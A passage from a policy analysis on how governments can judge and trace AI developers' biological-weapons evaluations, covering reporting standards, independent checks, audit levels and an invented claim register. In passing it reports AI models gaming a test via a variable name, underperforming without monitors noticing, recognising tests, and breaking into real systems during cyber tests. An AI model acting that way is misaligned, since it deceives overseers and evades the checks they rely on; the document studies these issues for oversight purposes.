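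The most likely explanation is that written tests measure knowledge, while laboratory work also requires practice, equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. A government should not treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift. It also should not assume that the disappointing result from Cambridge still holds for models from late 2026, especially given the laboratory successes AISI has reported.

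### What a full report would contain

Readers need to know how a tester produced a score to judge how far to trust it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what a developer should disclose. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and took inspiration from fields such as medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out what researchers should report about a clinical trial.

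The first version has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, and how people or software marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods for drawing out its ability |
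| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have contradicted it, predictions, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Most of these are ordinary facts that a tester would already have. But one of the interpretation criteria requires the developer to give "falsification" conditions, meaning the evidence that would have led it to a different conclusion, and to state whether it wrote them down before the test. Otherwise a company could interpret almost any set of scores as reassuring.

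STREAM currently covers only question benchmarks in chemistry and biology, which leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues think it could extend fairly easily to cyber tests. STREAM also rates the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test completely.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or no report at all.

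Two authors independently judged whether each benchmark met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and all three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. For Gemini, only one author did the first round, because time was short. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so this was not an outside test of the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

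Of the 23 criteria assessed, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. The total is 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion.

The figure of 16 overstates how much any one company reported, because it combines the best practice found anywhere in the three reports. o3's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly on its best-documented benchmark, and only 8 of 22 on another. Opus 4's report met at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark, and Gemini's at most 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things. Google DeepMind gave a margin of error for its virology score but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave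 a human comparison but no margin of error.

Leaving out a comparison can change what readers conclude from a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its scores were cause for concern. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version.

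Anthropic's report included a test of biological weapons knowledge with 33 private questions but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or the kind of planning a real attempt would involve.

These three reports are a small sample and are now old. The authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the GPT-6 Astra report fits that impression in some respects. For each of its four High-level tests, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the format and a human threshold. For three of them, it also gives the number of experts behind the threshold. These details should earn credit on several STREAM criteria, but listing them doesn't replace scoring the whole report.

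### How a change of format hid a real gain

The study's most useful case involves the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI tested o3 on it using multiple-choice questions with a single correct answer each. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit. When SecureBio tested the models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

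If a health ministry had read the o3 report in April 2025, it might have told its government that OpenAI's new model was no better at virology than the last one. The ministry would have reported the numbers correctly but missed a gain of nine percentage points, about a quarter of o1's score. Any other government relying on the same report would have made the same mistake. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation.

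OpenAI does not seem to have hidden anything. It disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But the report did not explain how the format might affect the result, as OpenAI clearly did for another benchmark that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

The 59% in the o3 report can still mislead people. OpenAI has since adopted SecureBio's harder format, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Scores for OpenAI's models in that format rose from 44% to about 56% in almost a year and a half, but an official who compared the new score with the 59% would think the models had got worse at virology.

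Even with the format settled, GPT-6 Astra has three defensible scores. OpenAI's plain score is 55.78% and its refusal-adjusted score is 63.11%. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8%. If an assessment gives one of these scores without saying how the tester treated refusals, readers may draw a false comparison with the next model's score.

### What else a reader cannot see

#### Discarded tests

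OpenAI retired two biology tests with GPT-6 Astra and explained why. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". The other test scored the model's DNA designs against another AI system's predictions, so a higher score could mean either that the model understood biology better or that it had learned to copy the other system's mistakes.

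These were two of the three tests that OpenAI had used to judge whether a model could do this kind of biological design. An assessment that quotes an earlier model's rating would not show that the company has since dropped most of that evidence.

In this case OpenAI told its readers, but a developer could quietly drop an awkward test, or run several versions and publish the most convenient one. McCaslin and colleagues cite examples from general capability testing, where companies have tried multiple variants of a model on a benchmark or compared their own models with rivals' outdated scores. They raise this as a possible future problem for safety tests and do not claim that it has happened there.

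Keeping a test for too long causes a related problem. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 verdict, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of had first appeared in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also uses tests run by people, so the verdict did not depend on automated ones alone. But in June the company had called the CB-2 question much less clear, and new tests would have been most useful then.

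#### Weak elicitation

A low score may reflect weak elicitation, as AISI's work on cyber tasks showed. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do. Without a full account of the elicitation, a reader can't estimate how far a model's true ability exceeds its score.

For its Critical-level tests, OpenAI also used "helpful-only" versions of GPT-6 Astra, which do not refuse dangerous requests. This removes one reason the tests could underestimate the model's abilities, but probably not all of them. On one test of protein function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35, below the ordinary version's 0.40.

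Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it underperformed deliberately on biology tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about deliberate underperformance here, mainly as a general concern about such models, and the published scores can't show whether it happened.

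#### Differences between the tested and released versions

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much can change in the last weeks before a launch. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on 26 October. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the screening of synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first version refused 2.1% of requests for this help, while earlier models had refused all of them.

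SecureBio reported this on 30 October. OpenAI supplied an updated version on 6 November, which refused 100% with the filters still off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused 100% throughout. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, four days after SecureBio delivered its final report.

Both 2.1% and 100% are accurate figures for "GPT-6.2 Astra before release", but they are hard to interpret without knowing which configuration was tested. The 2.1% figure still matters because a user might bypass the filters with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer. Outside testing was especially useful here because it led to a fix before the model's public release.

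Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it cut those blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, though it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model kept the same name, and a government that used the June report to describe its protections in September would have been wrong.

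Conversely, two names can refer to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A government can therefore learn from tests of Mythos what Fable could do if someone defeated its safeguards.

Reports can also change after publication. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra report on 9, 22 and 29 September, and one amendment corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. OpenAI also warns that the scores it shows for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the ones it published at launch. A claim register would need to record the report's date as well as the model's version.

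#### Details withheld as hazardous

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. They played an adversary with no specialist knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. It released the experts' overall verdict, quoted by Turner, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

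This is useful evidence, and it's hard to see how OpenAI could have safely published the rest. But readers have to trust the verdict, which depends on two people's judgement of which ideas were weak and which were dangerous. Other experts might have judged them differently.

### Why developers leave things out

The best reason for withholding a detail is that publishing it could be dangerous. This applies most strongly to test questions and to the methods that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. Developers also keep test questions private so that later models cannot memorise the answers, and those methods can be commercially valuable. Companies often prepare these reports under intense time pressure, which may explain some omissions.

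Reed and colleagues think developers could address most of these concerns and still inform readers. A company could publish one example question with the sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen, which would compromise very little of the test. It could also show its full elicitation methods to an independent third party, which would then publicly confirm that the methods followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for such a statement when a company withholds information for safety reasons.

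Some omissions have no such excuse. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report omits expert scores that were already available in other publications, so leaving them out protected nobody. The same is true of the number of questions in a published benchmark.

Companies also have an interest in the result. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which cost money and can drive away customers, such as the biologists Fable 5 blocked. This gives a developer a reason to stop testing after a reassuring result, or to set a threshold just above what the model can do. A reader of the published report would have trouble detecting either.

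Still, developers do publish findings that work against them. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence for that rating. In 2026 it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and disclosed that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests. Anthropic's June statement about what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards is at least as uncomfortable for the company. These disclosures are strong reasons to doubt that the reports are mere advertising.

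Developers' reports are better evidence about a model's abilities than about its safeguards. Admitting that a model is dangerous may hurt the company less than it seems, because it can also suggest that the model is impressive. But in each of these cases the company still released the model, at least to approved customers, on the grounds that its protections were good enough, and it has a larger commercial stake in that claim than in the admission of danger.

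Anthropic went further in September 2026 by disclosing that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. No law of the kinds described above clearly required it to publish this, and the news was not good for business. The disclosure is also evidence about real users, which no benchmark can provide. But only Anthropic can search its users' conversations on that scale, so outsiders cannot estimate how many similar cases it missed.

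## When does a finding count as independently checked?

Outsiders check some of what developers report. SecureBio tests models before release, AISI and CAISI run their own tests, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. An official could write "independently verified" beside any of this work in a national assessment. A reviewer would learn very little from the phrase, because it could refer to either a team that spent weeks attacking a model with its safeguards off or one that read a single company document and needed the company's permission to publish an opinion on it.

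### Six questions to ask about a check

An independent check is one whose design, conduct and publication the developer does not control. A developer may control one of these and not the others, and it can also influence a tester through money or access. Recording the answers to six questions is therefore more useful than arguing over whether a finding deserves the label:

- Who chose the test?
- Who ran it?
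- Who controlled access to the model?
- Who paid?
- Who could see the raw results?
- Who decided what to publish?

The choice of test can determine the result in advance. For example, OpenAI's question format hid o3's progress in virology. Whoever runs the test then decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities.

Raw results matter because a score doesn't show why a model passed. A tester who saw only scores could not have known that early versions of GPT-6 Astra were using a hint in a variable name.

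The effect of payment is harder to see. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept a narrow brief or soften the wording of a bad result, and neither would be visible in the finished report. Control over publication affects the whole body of evidence as well as the single result. If developers can block reports they dislike, the published checks will look more favourable than the full set.

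The answers are often hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### From repeating a score to running a full test

A government can rely on a developer to very different degrees. The table starts with the most dependent case.

| What the government does | Who chose the test | Who ran it | What the government sees | What it could easily miss |
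|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a published score | Developer | Developer | The model report | Almost any fault in the test or the score |
| Re-analyses the developer's data | Developer | Developer | The data the developer supplies | Weak elicitation, missing data |
| Reruns the developer's test | Developer | Government | Its own results | Flaws in the test's design |
| Runs its own test through the developer's interface | Government | Government | Its own results | Abilities that safeguards hide, unannounced changes to the model |
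| Runs its own test with safeguards removed and internal records open | Government | Government | Its own results and the developer's records | Deliberate concealment |

A ministry that quotes GPT-6 Astra's virology score from the model report has checked only its own copying.

Re-analysis can show that a developer's argument is weak, but it may take new evidence to show that its conclusion is probably right. In May, METR (2026) re-analysed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section concerned models that automate research, but the method would be the same for weapons. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one, and thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have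 rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

A government that reruns a developer's test can catch a faulty set-up, like the one behind the health scores that OpenAI had to correct after releasing GPT-6 Astra. But a rerun uses the same test design, so rerunning OpenAI's virology test on o3 would presumably have missed the same improvement that OpenAI's own run missed.

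AISI avoids that problem by writing its own biology and chemistry questions, which developers can't prepare for. This protection may weaken with use, because testing through a developer's interface sends the questions to the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments where the company can't watch, so that it can't prepare its next model for the same questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

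Evaluators rarely seem to get both a model with its safeguards removed and access to the developer's internal records. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards or none, which meets the first condition. METR has had unusually broad access to Anthropic's internal records, but the purpose was to study risks other than weapons.

Some checks don't fit this ranking. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight models, DeepSeek could not limit the testing or delay the results, although CAISI presumably saw none of the company's internal records. Publication terms can also change the ranking. If a government designs and runs an excellent test under a contract that lets the developer veto publication of the results, readers could learn less from it than from a critical re-analysis that nobody could block.

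### Hard cases

When a health ministry commissions a biology test from a contractor that also works for AI developers, the result may not be independent, even if the ministry chose the test, paid for it and decided what to publish. The contractor may have reused questions that a developer has already seen, and it may not want to offend a larger customer.

Overlaps like this are likely because few organisations can do the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models and wrote the virology test that OpenAI uses in its own reports. Accenture has many government clients.

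A shared contractor can also spread an honest mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. The tests were Anthropic's, but a government that hired the same partner could have received tests with the same fault and published the results as official.

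The ministry can address much of this by asking whether the contractor wrote new questions, how much of its income comes from developers, and whether any developer has seen the test. It should publish the answers with the result.

When a state cites another state's confidential result, the developer may have had no influence over the test. But the citing state did not run the test, probably did not see the raw results, and cannot publish them, so it may be unable to answer most of the six questions. For a reviewer, the citation is closer to a repeated score than to a test, and the reviewer cannot look up the original. The state that ran the test could help without revealing the result by confirming to the reviewer when it tested the model, which version it used and what access it had. If it refuses, the reviewer has only the citing state's account of the test.

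Outside test results that a developer publishes need similar care. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra presents SecureBio's results in the form OpenAI chose. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio published its own report, including its uncomfortable finding about DNA screening. Officials should cite the tester's own report where one exists.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outside audit can provide. The audits would cover a company's safety and security practices as a whole, so a weapons test would be only one part.

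| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests of dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment |
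| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; logs, safety documents and decision records; staff across several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Negligence; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision; all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
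| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers; full access for several independently chosen teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Audits at the two lower levels can detect errors but are much less likely to detect fraud. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most deliberate deception, though the auditors would still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

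Because of those remaining assumptions, Brundage and colleagues call only AAL-4 "treaty-grade". Someone who believed that a company would cheat whenever it could would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high, and rival states may well believe this about each other's companies. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even against a cheater with ample resources and strong motives, a standard they take from arms control verification. They suggest it might one day be used to verify US-China cooperation on basic safety standards. Governments would probably have to take part, partly because the auditors would need access to national security information.

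Nobody can carry out such an audit yet. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote and AAL-2 would be by mid-2026. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels possibly several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A small state could conceivably pay for an AAL-1 audit, but it would still need the company to agree.

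The wording of a finding matters a great deal at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues give a sample AAL-1 conclusion that begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". A national assessment that shortened this to "auditors found that the model cannot help with novel cyberattacks" would claim far more than the auditors had. An AAL-1 finding that a model is dangerous is more robust than a finding of no evidence, because testers usually measure greater ability when they have more time and deeper access.

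Even a correct result can mislead if it covers too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Auditors might examine a well-protected public model and miss a riskier version the company uses internally. Or the company might change a filter after the audit, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology blocks. Thieves could also copy a model's parameters and run it without safeguards, so a government that relies on those safeguards needs to know how well the developer protects the parameters.

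Each level combines time, access and independence, so the levels do not replace the six questions. The independence requirements rise with the level: AAL-1 requires standard conflict-of-interest disclosures, AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the company to pay. But a real audit could have access close to AAL-3 while the company still decided what the auditors could publish.

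### What METR could and could not confirm

METR's work with Anthropic comes close to that situation. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR published its opinion of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review is an example of an outside check with non-public access, although it did not cover chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic discusses elsewhere in the same report.

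METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Such agreement may not last long, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

METR could not confirm that Anthropic's evidence established the conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry that read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

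The review does less well on the six questions. Anthropic gathered the evidence and wrote the argument. METR worked only from the company's internal report and described its own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter any conclusions. Under a strict definition, this was not an independent check, because the developer controlled publication. It was still more critical than many checks that would qualify. A vetoed review might leave no public trace, so readers can't tell from the published ones how often developers use a veto.

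The risk report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They also have company hardware and a workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

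METR published two pieces of work with high access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They disagreed about a threshold the company had set for itself, much like the ones that determine a model's weapons-risk rating.

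The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of the deeper access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

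The October reviewers saw one document and published everything they wanted to. METR had far more access but could show readers much less of the evidence that had persuaded it. This trade-off between access and disclosure would probably be more severe for checks on weapons risk, because the evidence can be dangerous as well as commercially valuable.

Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewer reports anything. Anthropic's first search for cyber tests that had reached the real internet covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in.

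### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator that has access is not necessarily independent. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

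The objection about authority is the strongest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR depends on the company's continued consent. The objection about social ties is harder to judge. METR told Anthropic in both May and October that its evidence was inadequate. One would not expect that from an evaluator beholden to the company, but nobody can know whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been harsher.

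A partial answer is to let readers judge the evaluator's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers don't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. This would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, about six weeks before METR published the heavily redacted assessment.

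Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet, at least for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly. Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence instead. Weapons tests are somewhat easier to verify. A government can check a model's score on a set of virology questions, but it would have much more trouble checking whether the model could "meaningfully help" a novice, which is the kind of claim that determines the rating.

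### Short deadlines and limited access

*Frontier AI Auditing* objects that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Several of its contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models. They stand to gain from greater demand for audits, but the recent record supports the objection.

SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and at most a week with the corrected version. That was long enough to find one serious problem and confirm the repair, but far too short for an uplift trial like the eight-week one in Cambridge. As long as testers get only weeks with a model before its release, their reports will have to rely mainly on question benchmarks and red-teaming, and the best evidence of how much the model helps real people will come later,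 if at all.

AISI often can't retrain the closed models it tests, and the disputes of 2026 showed that even its basic access depends on goodwill.

Companies can give outside evaluators more access when they choose to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of misalignment risks, begun in February 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The fact that four competitors shared this material with one outside body weakens the argument that confidentiality makes deep access impractical. A government would still have to persuade them to do the same for weapons risk.

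Brundage and colleagues want contracts that give auditors enough time to design their tests, run them and analyse the results, with independent mediators to settle disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against it, as auditors in other fields already do. A government could adopt a milder form of this without anyone's consent by stating in its assessment how many days the testers had, which version of the model they tested and what the developer refused to show them.

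## Can reviewers trace which claims were checked?

Details about how a test was done help reviewers only if they can match them to particular statements in the assessment. A claim register records these matches in a table with one row for each claim. No government appears to have published one for AI weapons risk, so anyone designing one has to take its fields from related practice.

### What the register records

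| Field | What officials write down | Mistake it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One factual statement, with its qualifications | A sentence that combines a checked finding with an unchecked one |
| First source | The document where the result first appeared, with its date | A citation to someone else's summary |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it was a pre-release one | A result from an older model |
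| Test | Its name, format, size and scoring rule | A comparison between two different tests |
| Safeguards | On, off or partly off | A claim about ordinary users that comes from an unprotected model |
| Who ran it | The tester, and who paid | A company result under a government's name |
| Who checked it | The checker and what they did, or "nobody" | A check that consisted of reading the report |
| Date | When the test took place | A result that is out of date |
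| What the reviewer may see | Everything, part of it under conditions, or nothing | A claim that nobody outside can follow |

Even the fields that look trivial can mislead readers if they are wrong or missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test that AISI ran on Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect general-release models such as Fable 5. An official who didn't mention the missing safeguards could easily give the impression that any Fable user could achieve the same result.

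Inconsistent or imprecise names also make claims hard to trace. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. A statement such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is just as imprecise, because MATH is a family of tests. Their system traces that score to the advanced questions in one 500-question version, as reported by one outside organisation. STREAM also calls for the exact version.

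*Evaluation Cards* is probably the closest existing thing to a claim register. This public tool labels each test score as the developer's own, an outsider's or a joint effort, and covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can seldom compare two accounts. That party was often an outsider, so the figure is not the share of evidence that came from developers.

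When reviewers can trace a claim to several reports, the reports often disagree. Reuel and colleagues compared 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and 94 differed by more than their 5% threshold. They also looked for the basic settings someone would need to repeat a test. In 180 cases with both a developer's report and an outsider's, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. Developers were rarely the only source of results on safety benchmarks, but this is only mildly reassuring because a public collection can't include the private question sets that matter most for weapons.

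The label relies on testers to describe their own relationship to the developer, and a national register would share that weakness. A register also needs to identify the particular run of a test. *VERA* (2026), a paper about software for complying with the EU's AI Act, points out that if an exported result has no run number, reviewers can't tell from it which evaluation supports a company's regulatory filing. The same would be true of a result in a ministry's spreadsheet.

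### An invented assessment with eight claims

Everything in the following example is fictional. Estmark is a mid-sized country that can test open-weight models but has no access to closed ones. In November 2026 it publishes an assessment of whether AI could help someone in the country make a biological weapon. Much of its evidence concerns Orrin 3, a closed model from a company called Orrin. The assessment includes this register:

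| Claim | First source | Model version and safeguards | Test and who ran it | Who checked it | Date | What the reviewer may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orrin 3 scores 57% on virology troubleshooting, against 35% for experts | Orrin's model report | Orrin 3, pre-release; off | 300 questions; Orrin | Nobody | June 2026 | The published report |
| 2. Orrin 3 does not help novices with laboratory work | Orrin's model report | Orrin 2; off | Uplift trial with 60 people; a contractor paid by Orrin | Nobody | January 2026 | A one-page summary |
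| 3. Orrin 3's safeguards stop 99% of harmful biology requests | Orrin's model report | Orrin 3, release version; on | Private set of requests; Orrin | Nobody | July 2026 | The percentage |
| 4. A foreign institute found no serious weakness in those safeguards | The institute's confidential summary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | August 2026 | Nothing |
| 5. Pell 2, an open-weight model, is worse than Estmark's experts at virology troubleshooting | Estmark's test report | Pell 2, exact file recorded; removed | 120 private questions; Estmark's health institute | A university reran the test | September 2026 | Everything, with the questions in a secure room |
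| 6. All DNA suppliers in Estmark screen their orders | Inspection report | Not applicable | 40 trial orders; health inspectors | The national audit office | May 2026 | The report without the order details |
| 7. No domestic group is both willing and able to make a biological weapon | Intelligence assessment | Not applicable | Analysts' judgement; the intelligence service | A second team in the service | September 2026 | One paragraph |
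| 8. The overall risk is low | The assessment itself | Not applicable | Officials' judgement from claims 1 to 7 | Nobody | November 2026 | The published reasoning |

A reviewer can find one error just by reading across a row. Claim 2 is about Orrin 3, but the contractor's volunteers used Orrin 2. An official presumably saw the trial in Orrin 3's model report and assumed it involved the new model. The claim may still be true, but its source can't support it.

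Claim 1 is easier to trace. The reviewer opens the model report, finds the same score and confirms that Orrin tested a pre-release version, but can't check the score any further because nobody else ran the test. Claim 3 is harder to trace than claim 1 because the reviewer finds only a percentage. Orrin wrote the requests, and the reviewer doesn't know whether they included jailbreaks or only direct questions that almost any filter would catch.

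The reviewer writes to the foreign institute about claim 4. The institute confirms that it had access to Orrin 3 for nine days in August, but won't say whether its finding came from its own attacks or from reading Orrin's 99% figure. The finding may therefore repeat the developer's result rather than independently confirm it.

Claim 5 is the easiest to trace to its evidence. The reviewer can download Pell 2, confirm that it is the same file and rerun the questions. The audit office can vouch for claim 6, though the inspectors covered only suppliers inside Estmark and someone could order from abroad. The reviewer has only one paragraph and the service's assurance for claim 7. Claim 8 has no evidence of its own, so it can be no stronger than the argument that connects it to the other claims.

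### Does "low risk" survive without the developer?

If the reviewer crosses out the three claims that came from Orrin, claim 5 remains, but it concerns an open-weight model that is probably months behind the best closed ones. Claim 4 may only repeat claim 3. The reviewer then has no checkable evidence of how much the most capable models would help an attacker.

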